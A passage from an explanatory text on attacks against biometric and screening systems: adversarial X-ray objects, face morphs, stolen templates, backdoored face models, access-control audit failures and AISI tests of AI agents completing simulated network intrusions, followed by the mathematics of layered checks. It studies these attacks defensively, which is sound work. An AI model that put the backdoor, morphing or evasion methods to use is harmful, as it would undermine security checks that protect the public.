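An attacker who has to pass the scanner could try to confuse its model instead. Patterns like those on the adversarial glasses wouldn't work, because X-rays remove nearly all colour and surface texture. So in *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) optimised the shape and arrangement of small objects packed near a prohibited item, without covering it. They simulated how each shape would look in an X-ray image and adjusted it to mislead an open detector, much as earlier researchers had adjusted pixels to mislead a face matcher.

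They measured the effect using mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real items it finds. mAP combines the two across all confidence thresholds and averages the result over item types, so a perfect detector scores 100%.

Their main digital test used OPIXray, a public dataset of 8,885 X-ray images containing five types of blade. They trained four detectors on it and attacked each with full knowledge of the model. As a control, they also added objects whose shape and position they had not optimised.

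| Detector | mAP, clean images | mAP, ordinary objects added | mAP, optimised objects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2% | 61.5% | 19.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9% | 53.1% | 23.3% |
| DOAM | 74.0% | 67.8% | 23.1% |
| LIM | 73.1% | 66.4% | 22.5% |

Extra clutter accounts for 6 to 12 points of the loss, and the optimisation for most of the rest. Even on clean images, no detector scored above 41% for straight knives, so a smuggler would have had a fair chance of getting one through without any adversarial object. On HiXray, a larger dataset of airport images that includes batteries, liquids and lighters, the attack lowered scores by about 30 points on average but barely affected the detection of laptops, probably because they fill so much of the image.

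For the physical test, Liu and colleagues made the objects, packed them in boxes with ordinary belongings and ran them through a commercial scanner of a type used at stations and airports. This produced 80 images. The table shows how two detectors performed.

| Condition | DOAM mAP | Faster R-CNN mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial objects | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Optimised arrangement | 33.2% | 24.7% |
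| Optimised arrangement, slightly disturbed | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| Random arrangement | 76.2% | 75.6% |

A smuggler cannot fully control how things settle in a moving bag, so the third row, which still shows a large loss, is probably a better guide than the second. The objects also needed little tailoring, since a set optimised on a dataset with other kinds of prohibited item reduced DOAM's mAP for blades to 45.5% in the physical test.

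However, mAP can fall without the detector missing more weapons. The main attack counted as successful whenever the detector gave the wrong label. If the detector labels a folding knife as a straight knife, mAP falls, but the alarm still sounds and an officer opens the bag. Liu and colleagues also tested a version designed to make the detector report no objects. In the digital test on DOAM, this version lowered mAP less than the main attack (to 38.8%, against 23.1%) but caused more misses (1,632 against 1,274). A buyer who compared the attacks only by mAP would therefore wrongly judge this version less dangerous.

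The defences only partly worked. Adding random patches to the training images raised DOAM's mAP under attack from 23.1% to 46.7%, with almost no loss on clean images. Training an SSD detector on the adversarial objects worked better, with an mAP of 53.5% under attack and 73.5% on clean images. Training on a standard pixel attack helped little, which fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks.

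A separate classifier that tried to spot bags containing adversarial objects was right only 57% to 77% of the time when the objects came from a method not used in its training. Liu and colleagues conclude that it failed to generalise, but it evidently still ranked the images well. Its area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random attacked image above a random clean one, was between 96.5% and 98.9%. This suggests that its threshold was in the wrong place. An operator could correct the threshold with examples of the new attack, but they would have to obtain them first.

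### Hiding from cameras

Researchers have run similar attacks on person detectors, the models that find people in video before other software tries to recognise or follow them. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed that a printed pattern could hide someone from YOLOv2, an open detector. Liu and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues later attacked detectors that find pedestrians by their body heat. Changing the type of camera therefore may not solve the problem.

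A surveillance camera gives the defender more chances to detect an attacker than a baggage scanner does. A bag may pass through the scanner only once, so a single miss is enough. Like the forehead patch, a pattern that hides someone crossing a station has to work in nearly every frame, and often on several cameras. A guard watching the screen can also see a person the software has missed.

### From open detectors to closed ones

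In *X-Adv*, Liu and colleagues used a commercial X-ray scanner but ran its images through detectors they had trained themselves, because the vendor treated its detection software as a business secret. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims a successful attack on a commercial X-ray inspection system. The drop from 95.4% to 24.7% was measured on an open Faster R-CNN model, so it does not show how vulnerable a certified airport scanner is.

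There is some reason to expect the attack to work on commercial detectors, because the objects fooled detectors other than the one used to design them, and vendors train their models for much the same task. In the phone-screen experiment on face recognition, patterns made with open models also fooled a closed commercial camera about half the time. Keeping a model secret makes an attack harder to prepare but does not remove the weakness.

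A deployed scanner may also have protections that the laboratory detectors lacked. The adversarial objects distorted flat images, whereas CT software works from a three-dimensional map. An outlier check like the one Holden and colleagues describe might flag such an object itself. Attackers also get few chances to experiment, because a smuggler whose trick fails can be caught with the weapon, while someone who fails a selfie check at home can try again. Liu and colleagues concede that human inspectors would still make it hard to get a prohibited item through.

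An attacker would have a much better chance of evading a scanner if he had one to study. In 2014, Mowery and colleagues published an independent security analysis of the Rapiscan Secure 1000, a full-body X-ray scanner that US airports had used until 2013. Using a machine they had bought second-hand, they found that someone who understood how it formed its image could hide guns, knives and explosives from it. They also showed that malicious software inside the scanner could undermine it. The physical attack exploited the limits of what the sensor could register, and the software attack changed the image before anyone saw it. Neither attack targeted a neural network, and a better model would not have fixed either problem.

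Such independent studies are rare because the information needed for them is seldom public. Authorities do not normally publish the detection rates of certified airport scanners, since a list of weak points would help smugglers. Maryland's school study leaves out details of individual schools because state law protects them. But a school or airport that cannot see test results has to rely on the vendor's claims, as Evolv's customers did.

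Before publication, Liu and colleagues reported their results and countermeasures to two providers of X-ray inspection systems and to an airport user. The providers can now test the same objects on their own software, which outsiders cannot do. The size of the risk to certified scanners will remain unknown until an independent laboratory runs the same test and publishes at least a summary.

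## What if the attacker alters the records, the software or the network instead?

Suppose an attacker replaces an employee's stored face reference for an office gate with one made from his own face. He can then use her badge without a disguise. Presentation attack detection (PAD) correctly classifies him as a live person, and the matcher correctly matches his face to the reference. A stricter matching threshold would not stop him, because there is no false match to reject.

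The attacker needs even less elsewhere in the system. The decision server turns the matcher's score into permission to enter, so someone who can change its settings can lower the threshold or add himself to the list of authorised staff. The door controller drives the lock, so someone who can send it commands can open the door without showing the camera anything. On a baggage scanner, an intruder could raise the alarm threshold or alter the picture on the officer's screen.

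USPS OIG's *ePACS Access Controls* (2026), an alert from the US Postal Service's inspector general, describes a badge system made up of readers, databases of user rights, controllers that process decisions and operate the doors, and a central program that manages them all. It warns of insufficient access controls over the controllers and a shared file store. The inspector general withheld the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether an intruder could have opened doors.

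### One passport for two people

An attacker with no access to the computers may still be able to trick officials into storing a false reference. Some passport offices let applicants supply their own photo, and border gates later compare the traveller with it. An attacker can exploit this with a morph, an image that blends two or more faces. An accomplice with a clean record applies in his own name but submits a morph of his face and the attacker's. The official sees a reasonable likeness and issues the passport, which either man can then use. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, call such a passport a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Forgery checks will not detect the fraud because the passport is authentic.

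The circle used earlier to illustrate face templates also shows why a morph works. Suppose the accomplice's template is at 0° and the attacker's at 90°, so their similarity is cos 90°, or 0. An ideal morph lies halfway between them, at 45°, and its similarity to each is cos 45°, or 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the matcher accepts both men against the morph, although it would not match them to each other. A threshold above 0.71 would reject the morph, but also any genuine traveller whose template had turned by more than 45° since the photo was taken. Because passports can be ten years old, ageing would cause too many of these false rejections.

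Better matchers are still vulnerable to morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing public test, measures the share of morphs that match both contributors at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. Over seven years, five leading developers greatly reduced how often their matchers rejected genuine users, but vulnerability to morphs fell little if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. This is probably because the threshold for a given FMR is set using pairs of different people, who usually score far lower than a morph and either of its contributors. Mei Ngan of NIST hopes that if developers learn to separate twins, "the morphing problem may naturally go away". To do this, a matcher would need to place pictures of the same person very close together, which would allow a much higher threshold.

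People are no better at spotting morphs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde reported that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs as matches for the fraudster. Telling them about morphs improved their performance by only 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Ngan and Grother add that morphs are harder for people to spot when the people whose faces are blended are the same sex and similar in age and race.

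Activists demonstrated the attack in 2018 by obtaining a genuine German passport with a photo that blended one member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) also cites Slovenian police, who reported more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport in 12 months. The cases involved Albanian citizens and a professional service offering a route to Canada.

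Other agencies have found far fewer morphs. In a survey of 20 agencies described in Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye. Because people detect morphs poorly, these low counts are weak evidence of how many are in circulation.

### Detecting a morph

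A single-image detector examines only the suspect photo, looking for traces left by the blending software, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the iris. Retouching the photo, or printing and scanning it, can remove some of these traces. A differential detector also uses a second photo known to be genuine, such as one a border gate has just taken.

In August 2025, NIST reported that single-image detectors, at a false detection rate of 1%, caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had been trained on, but their accuracy could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90%, depending on the morphing tool. In May 2026, Ngan still cited about 72% at a 1% false detection rate for one of the leading differential detectors.

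The trusted photo helps because it shows who is travelling. A differential detector can compare it with the passport photo and look for another person's features, which remain even if the attacker has removed every trace of the morphing software. The comparison is still difficult because, as Ngan and Grother explain, a morph's similarity score tends to fall between the typical scores for two photos of the same person and for photos of different people. Ageing, surgery or a poor picture can lower a genuine traveller's score into the same range.

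False alarms limit how widely an agency can use such a detector. Suppose a passport office handles 10,000 renewals a day, one of which contains a morph, and has a trusted earlier photo of each applicant. At 72% detection and 1% false detection, staff would investigate 100 honest applicants a day and find about five morphs a week, or roughly 140 false alarms for each morph found. At the stricter false detection rate of 0.3% used in NIST's current summary table, false alarms would fall to 30 a day, but the detector would miss more morphs. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

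A morph detector at an automated gate adds false rejections to those from the matcher. Ngan and Grother say an operator might relax the matcher to compensate, which would admit more ordinary impostors. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries known to take photos under supervision. That would reduce false alarms, provided those countries' photos are as trustworthy as the operator assumes.

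A passport office may also be able to use its existing face search to spot morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces. If a search of past applicants with a renewal photo returns fairly high scores for two different people, the photo may be a morph of both. Ngan and Grother recommend combining such a search with both kinds of morph detector and a comparison with the applicant's earlier photos. If the results consistently suggest a morph, the office can ask the applicant to come in for a new photo.

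### What live enrolment changes

Taking the photo under supervision at the passport office prevents the applicant from submitting a morph. Ngan and Grother consider this one of the most effective defences. The main drawback is that applicants have to travel, but an agency can reduce this by authorising trained photographers at town halls or post offices to send it pictures directly.

An unattended booth gives less assurance. It needs PAD, because an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph, and its hardware has to prevent anyone from uploading a different file. A phone app also needs protection against injection. People can also evade the capture rules. Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, describes breaches of the live-capture policy for Australian electronic visas. His department suspects that in most cases travel or immigration agents were responsible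 and profited from helping applicants. Even a perfect capture process would not remove morphs from passports already issued, which remain usable until they expire.

A supervised photo does not prove the applicant's name. That still has to be established from documents, and remote services often have only a picture of the document. The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally tested seven systems that check such pictures, using identity documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones from a federal laboratory. In *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, Biometric Update judged that none of the seven was robust.

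Five systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the security threshold, and four rejected too many genuine ones. One system met the minimum on every measure, so the headline is somewhat harsher than the results. The next most secure system accepted almost 5.7% of fakes. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document.

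Even the best of these systems would be little help against a passport with a morphed photo, so an agency needs to check the document and control how the photo is taken.

### Stolen and replaced templates

In August 2019 the review site vpnMentor reported that its researchers had found an unprotected online database belonging to BioStar 2, a door-control platform from the Korean company Suprema. They counted 27.8 million records and estimated that the data included fingerprints of more than a million people, as well as face data and unencrypted passwords. Suprema later said the incident affected a limited number of users of its cloud service. The researchers also said they could edit records and add users, so an intruder might have been able to enrol their own fingerprint instead of copying somebody else's.

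An attacker can use stolen templates to prepare a presentation attack. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Mai and colleagues trained a neural network to turn templates back into faces. At a false accept rate of 0.1% on one public dataset, a matcher accepted 95% of the reconstructed faces when comparing them with the photo that had produced the template, and 58% when comparing them with a different photo of the same person. The 58% figure is more relevant to a gate that has re-enrolled its users since the theft. The experiment was digital, so an attacker would still have to get the reconstructed face past presentation attack detection (PAD).

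Attackers can use stolen photos without reconstructing them, and the photos may leak from a supplier. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) failed to protect 184,000 facial images of travellers before a data breach in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020). The inspector general found that a subcontractor had copied the images to its own network, which attackers then broke into.

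An attacker who replaces a stored face template does not need a convincing copy of the victim's face. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David of the German company ERNW demonstrated this on Windows Hello for Business, the version of Microsoft's sign-in system for company accounts. Someone with administrator rights on a computer could decrypt its template database, insert his own face under another user's name, and then sign in as that user by looking at the camera.

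The attack can help even an administrator who already controls the computer, because the other user's sign-in may unlock company systems that the local administrator cannot reach. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security blocks the attack by keeping the matching and templates in an isolated part of the computer, but many computers lack the hardware it needs.

### Terminals, websites and suppliers

The terminal beside a door is a computer, and its software can contain flaws unrelated to face recognition. In 2024 the security company Kaspersky reported 24 vulnerabilities in biometric terminals made by ZKTeco, a Chinese manufacturer. One allowed text in a QR code to alter a database query, so the terminal accepted the visitor as an authorised user. Others exposed stored biometric data, or let an attacker on the network add a person to the database or take control of the device. When Kaspersky published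 its findings, it did not know whether ZKTeco had issued fixes.

A similar database flaw affected airport security in the same year. US airline crews can use the Known Crewmember scheme to bypass ordinary passenger screening, and a related scheme establishes who may sit in the cockpit. Some small airlines managed their staff lists for both schemes through the FlyCASS website. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that its login page passed user input unsafely to the database. They gained administrator access to one airline's account and added a fictitious employee, whom the site listed as authorised for both schemes.

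The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) replied that no government data or systems had been compromised and that it did not rely on this database alone to verify crew members. The researchers did not try to pass a checkpoint, so they did not show that the fictitious employee would have got through. The flaw they found was in a small supplier's website, which no improvement to the checkpoint scanners would have protected.

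Some operators leave administration interfaces exposed to the internet, and finding one takes far less skill than designing an adversarial pattern. Modat, a Dutch security company, reported in 2025 that it had found about 49,000 misconfigured building access systems online. Some exposed photos and biometric data, and some would have let an intruder edit employee records or change who could enter.

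Suppliers may also have privileged access after installation. By April 2025, TSA was using more than 2,100 machines to compare travellers' faces with their identity documents. A 2026 audit found that a vendor could extract images of passports and driving licences during repairs and upgrades without TSA's knowledge, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*. TSA did not track these extractions and could not confirm that the vendor had properly deleted the images. The machines' routine deletion generally worked, and the published summary does not say that anyone misused the data. But a technician who can install upgrades may also be able to change how a machine makes decisions, and so may anyone who steals the technician's credentials.

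### A backdoor in the model

An attacker can also tamper with the model. A backdoored model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The attacker can plant the backdoor by altering the training data or the finished model's parameters.

Chen, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They added pictures with a trigger to the training data and labelled them as the target person. About 50 such pictures were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time. Their models chose a name from a fixed list, as in the 2016 experiment with adversarial glasses, so the rate does not apply directly to a gate. A backdoor is more reusable than those glasses, because anyone who wears the trigger may pass.

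Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss a backdoor because the trigger is unlikely to appear in the test images, so a backdoored model can still have a very low false match rate (FMR). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find just by submitting inputs and examining the answers. The proof shows only that such an attack is possible, and there appears to be no public record of a backdoored model at a real gate. An attacker who can already edit the user database has little reason to try something so complicated. The attack makes more sense for someone at a supplier whose model many customers install.

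### Who can change the records

Many of these attacks require an account with the right permissions, so an operator needs to know who has those permissions. A 2026 inspector general's audit of CBP found that effectively all of its more than 76,000 network users could use a highly privileged service account. Any of them could have changed passwords, permissions and security settings, or taken over accounts with access to sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Sensitive data at CBP includes biometrics.

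Jamison (2026) adds in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* that auditors found over 100 paths by which users could give themselves administrator rights. CBP had failed to promptly disable 20% of the sampled accounts of departed employees and 15% of the identified accounts of departed contractors. Among employees who had changed jobs within the agency, 17% kept access they no longer needed. CBP accepted all 12 recommendations and says it has revoked the excessive privileges the auditors identified.

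TSA had similar but apparently less severe problems. It had granted elevated permissions without authorisation and failed to review every privileged account on two critical systems in 2023 and 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026). Staff blamed a manual process that used spreadsheets to track thousands of accounts across 79 systems. On average, TSA also took longer than the required 30 minutes after notification to close the accounts of people dismissed for cause.

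*TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the inspector general warned of "catastrophic damage". However, the auditors also found that TSA had largely kept up with security patches on the two platforms they scanned. *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (Kimery, 2026) notes that the audit showed neither an attack nor a link between these accounts and the face-matching machines at checkpoints. The findings are evidence of poor control over the surrounding computers, but they do not prove that someone could have changed a checkpoint's decisions.

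A third audit found errors in the records. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that TSA failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports and that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* adds that the vetting systems could also hold inaccurate information about workers' identities and authorised access levels. A face gate would admit a worker with such a badge even without an attack, because his face matches his record and the record lists him as authorised.

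### What each protection prevents

Template protection is meant to make a stolen record useless. Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Hashing does not work directly for faces, because two captures of the same person are never identical, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely.

One solution, the fuzzy commitment scheme that Juels and Wattenberg proposed in 1999, uses an error-correcting code. At enrolment, the system converts the template into a string of bits, *b*, and picks a random codeword, *c*. It stores only these two values:

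*c* ⊕ *b* and hash(*c*)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ. When the person returns, the system combines the stored value with her new template, *b*′. This gives *c* with an error wherever the two templates differ. If there are few enough errors, the code corrects them, and the hash confirms the result.

In a toy version with only two codewords, 00000 and 11111, suppose *b* is 10110 and *c* is 11111. The stored value is 01001. A new capture of 10010 differs from the original in one bit. It gives 11011, which the code corrects to 11111, so the person gets in. A stranger's capture of 01101 gives 00100, which the code corrects to 00000, so the hash does not match.

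A real system uses a very large number of codewords, so guessing *c* directly is impractical. But a thief can try other people's faces against the stolen record on his own computer, where nobody limits the number of attempts. If the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 10,000, he will need about 10,000 faces on average to find one that works. Template protection therefore cannot be stronger than the matcher's ability to distinguish people. It also does not stop an attacker with write access from replacing the record with a valid one made from his own face. To prevent that, the system has to sign each record together with the person's name, using a key the attacker cannot reach.

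Other protections restrict who can make changes:

| Protection | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware isolation | A protected part of the device stores the keys and templates and does the matching | Malware or a local administrator reading or swapping templates | False enrolment, flaws in the protected part, and commands sent straight to the lock |
| Separated duties | One person enters a new user or permission and another approves it | A single bribed employee or stolen account enrolling an intruder | Collusion, or an administrator account that can bypass the approval step |
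| Signed models | The device runs a model only if its developer's digital signature is valid | Someone replacing or altering the model after the developer has signed it | A backdoor planted before signing, a stolen signing key, or a changed threshold outside the signed file |

An approval rule would have given CBP little protection while every user could access an account that could change permissions. Separating duties works only if the software enforces it and nobody has an account that can switch it off.

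### Cheaper intrusion with AI agents

Breaking into a network used to take hours of skilled work, which protected many small operators because they weren't worth the effort. AI agents, models that can run commands and act on the results, are reducing the work required. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with simulated networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, going from a first foothold to control of a company's network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

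In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

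The improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts in each case. A low success rate is also less reassuring when the intruder is software rather than a person, because repeating an attempt takes little effort. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time.

However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert staff and ruin the next four. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests also did not include a biometric database or a door controller, although an attacker may be able to reach either through an ordinary office network.

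The results matter most to an operator with old accounts, unpatched terminals and many routes to administrator rights, because an AI agent can quickly search for these weaknesses, and there may be nobody watching. Agents make less difference when the controller is isolated from the office network or the attack depends on bribing an enrolment clerk.

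## How much protection does an extra layer add?

Defence in depth relies on each control to stop attackers who get past the previous one. How often this works depends on whether a pair of controls tends to miss the same attacks. If each misses 5% of attacks, together they may miss anywhere from 0% to 5%.

### Independent and correlated misses

Suppose a gate opens only if a visitor passes two checks, A and B, each of which misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, B also misses 5% of the attacks that got past A, so 0.25% of all attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both.

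To see what happens without independence, count each miss as 1 and each detection as 0. If A's miss rate is *p* and B's is *q*, the standard deviations are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the covariance is P(both miss) − *pq*. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which rearranges to:

P(both miss) = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

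With both miss rates at 5% and *r* at 0.5, the chance that both layers miss is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. This is about ten times the 0.25% chance if their misses were independent.

| Correlation | Attacks that both miss | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Chance of success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% | 16% |
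| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% | 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 40% |

The last column treats the ten attempts as independent, which is roughly right for someone who brings a different spoof each time.

When checks are good, correlation between their misses causes a larger proportional increase in the share of attacks that get past both. Two independent checks that each miss 1 attack in 1,000 will both miss about 1 in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 between their misses raises that to about 1 in 10,000.

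### The cost to genuine users

Genuine users also have to pass both checks. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them independently, about 9.8% (1 − 0.95²) will fail at least one. Correlation between these errors lowers the share rejected, to 7.4% at *r* = 0.5, because more of the rejections fall on the same people.

An operator can also combine checks in other ways. These figures assume independent checks, each with a 5% error rate in both directions:

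| Rule for opening the gate | Attacks that pass | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the only check | 5% | 5% |
| Pass both of two | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Pass either of two | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| Pass at least two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Pass all three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Admitting people who pass either of two checks is less secure than using one check, and operators can adopt this rule by accident. A gate that lets people type a PIN when the camera rejects them appears to have two layers of protection, but an attacker needs to beat only the easier check.

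An operator could also tighten the first check instead of adding a second. Suppose a check's scores for attacks and genuine users follow bell curves of equal width, and it misses 5% of attacks and rejects 5% of genuine users. If the operator tightened it until it rejected 9.8% of genuine users, it would miss about 2.3% of attacks. Two independent checks at the original setting would reject the same share of genuine users but miss only 0.25% of attacks, so a second check is well worth adding. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 2.6%, and the operator would do slightly better by tightening the first check and saving the money.

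### Why two checks miss the same attack

Sometimes a single cause defeats several controls at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the matcher and presentation attack detection (PAD) use the same camera feed, an attacker who replaces the feed deceives both. Engineers can find many such causes by tracing what the controls share, such as a camera, a network or an administrator account.

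Checks with nothing in common can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Reliability researchers developed a model of this for software, and Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply it to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. For a particular attack *x*, let θ_A(*x*) be the probability that check A misses it and θ_B(*x*) the probability that B does. These are the difficulty functions. If P(*x*) is how often attackers use *x*, and Q_A and Q_B are the overall miss rates, then:

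P(both miss) = Σ P(*x*) θ_A(*x*) θ_B(*x*) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

In the model, checks A and B err independently on any one attack. Their misses are still correlated across attacks if the attacks that are hard for A are also hard for B.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both checks have the same difficulty function, θ, so the covariance becomes the variance of θ. A variance cannot be negative, so the pair never does better than two independent checks, and it does as well only if every attack is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller allowed the two functions to differ, so the covariance can be negative and the pair can do better than independent checks.

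An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 90% of attackers bring a photo and 10% a mask, and three checks each miss 5% of attacks overall:

| | Photos | Masks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| B misses | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| C misses | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| A and B both miss | 0.01% | 16.8% | 1.7% |
| A and C both miss | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

The three checks perform equally well on average, but A and C together miss about one twenty-fourth as many attacks as A and B. Average results alone would not reveal this difference. The best pair is therefore not necessarily the two checks that perform best individually, which is why Littlewood and Strigini urge testers to measure intrusion detectors by type of attack.

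Most face matchers in the older studies accepted good photos of an enrolled person. The matcher at a face gate therefore adds almost no protection against such photos beyond what presentation attack detection (PAD) provides, although it is still very good at stopping a stranger who shows his own face.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making layers differ. Separation isolates the layers from shared causes of failure, for example by giving them separate power supplies. In forced diversity, designers require different methods or components and hope that their weaknesses will differ. In tailored diversity, designers know which attacks tend to get past one layer and choose another that is strong against those attacks, as with A and C.

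Whether parts of a system count as separate depends on the attack. The internet's root name servers, which direct traffic to the right domains, stood at 13 sites when Littlewood and Strigini wrote. Physically destroying them all, or guessing a different password for each, would have taken about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But someone who found a flaw in software that all of them ran could have broken into all 13 with little extra work.

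### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately have unrelated faults. Engineers had hoped they would, so that several versions could run side by side and outvote a faulty one. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out shared faults.

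Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and checked the results against a trusted program. The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on some inputs eight of them failed together. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if the failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, as quoted on the blog of Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*.

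When asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which suggests why their programs shared mistakes. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused some of them of inaccuracy. However, the students all worked from the same specification, which may itself have caused some of the shared mistakes.

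The result held up in 2026, when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares expected and actual coincident failures:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
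| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The three figures for the AI agents are almost identical, which suggests that mostly the same few hundred inputs were hard in every language. Changing the vendor and the language did not remove these hard cases. Face recognition systems from different suppliers may also share hard cases if the suppliers train on the same public datasets or start from the same open model.

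A second version can still help. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, multi-version systems were on average much more reliable than single versions, though less reliable than they would be if the versions failed independently. They also cite an experiment in which combinations of methods for finding software faults did better than independence would predict.

A buyer therefore can't find the joint miss rate of two checks by multiplying the rates in their brochures. It has to come from testing both checks on the same attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that a pair misses less than 0.25% of one kind of attack takes about 1,200 attempts without a joint miss. Showing that it misses less than one in a million takes about three million attempts. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification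 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

### When the attacker picks the hard case

An attacker can search for a weakness that both layers share, rather than hitting one by chance as random inputs do, so the average over P(*x*) no longer describes his chance of success. If he knows the system well, that chance is the largest value of θ_A(*x*) θ_B(*x*) among the attacks he can carry out.

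In the example with photos and masks, a deliberate attacker brings a mask. His chance of getting past both A and B is 16.8%, ten times the average of 1.7%. Against A and C it is still only 0.2%, because neither photos nor masks are hard for both checks to detect. Pairing checks with complementary weaknesses therefore helps even more against a deliberate attacker than against a random mix of attacks. But it helps only against attacks that somebody thought to test, and the attacker may find one that is neither a photo nor a mask.

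### Adding the scores of four PAD algorithms

The best evidence that combining AI checks helps comes from NIST's 2023 test of face PAD software. Ngan and colleagues took four of the more accurate algorithms, each from a different developer, and added their scores for each picture. They did this once for attackers trying to impersonate someone and again, with a partly different set of four, for attackers trying to hide their identity. The table compares the APCER of the best single algorithm with that of the combination, at a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine pictures. NIST has not disclosed what the numbered attack types are.

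| Aim and type of attack | Best single algorithm | Four combined |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation, type 1 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Impersonation, type 4 | 13% | 10% |
| Impersonation, type 7 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Impersonation, close-up photo or replay | 0.5% | 0% |
| Hiding, type 2 | 12% | 1% |
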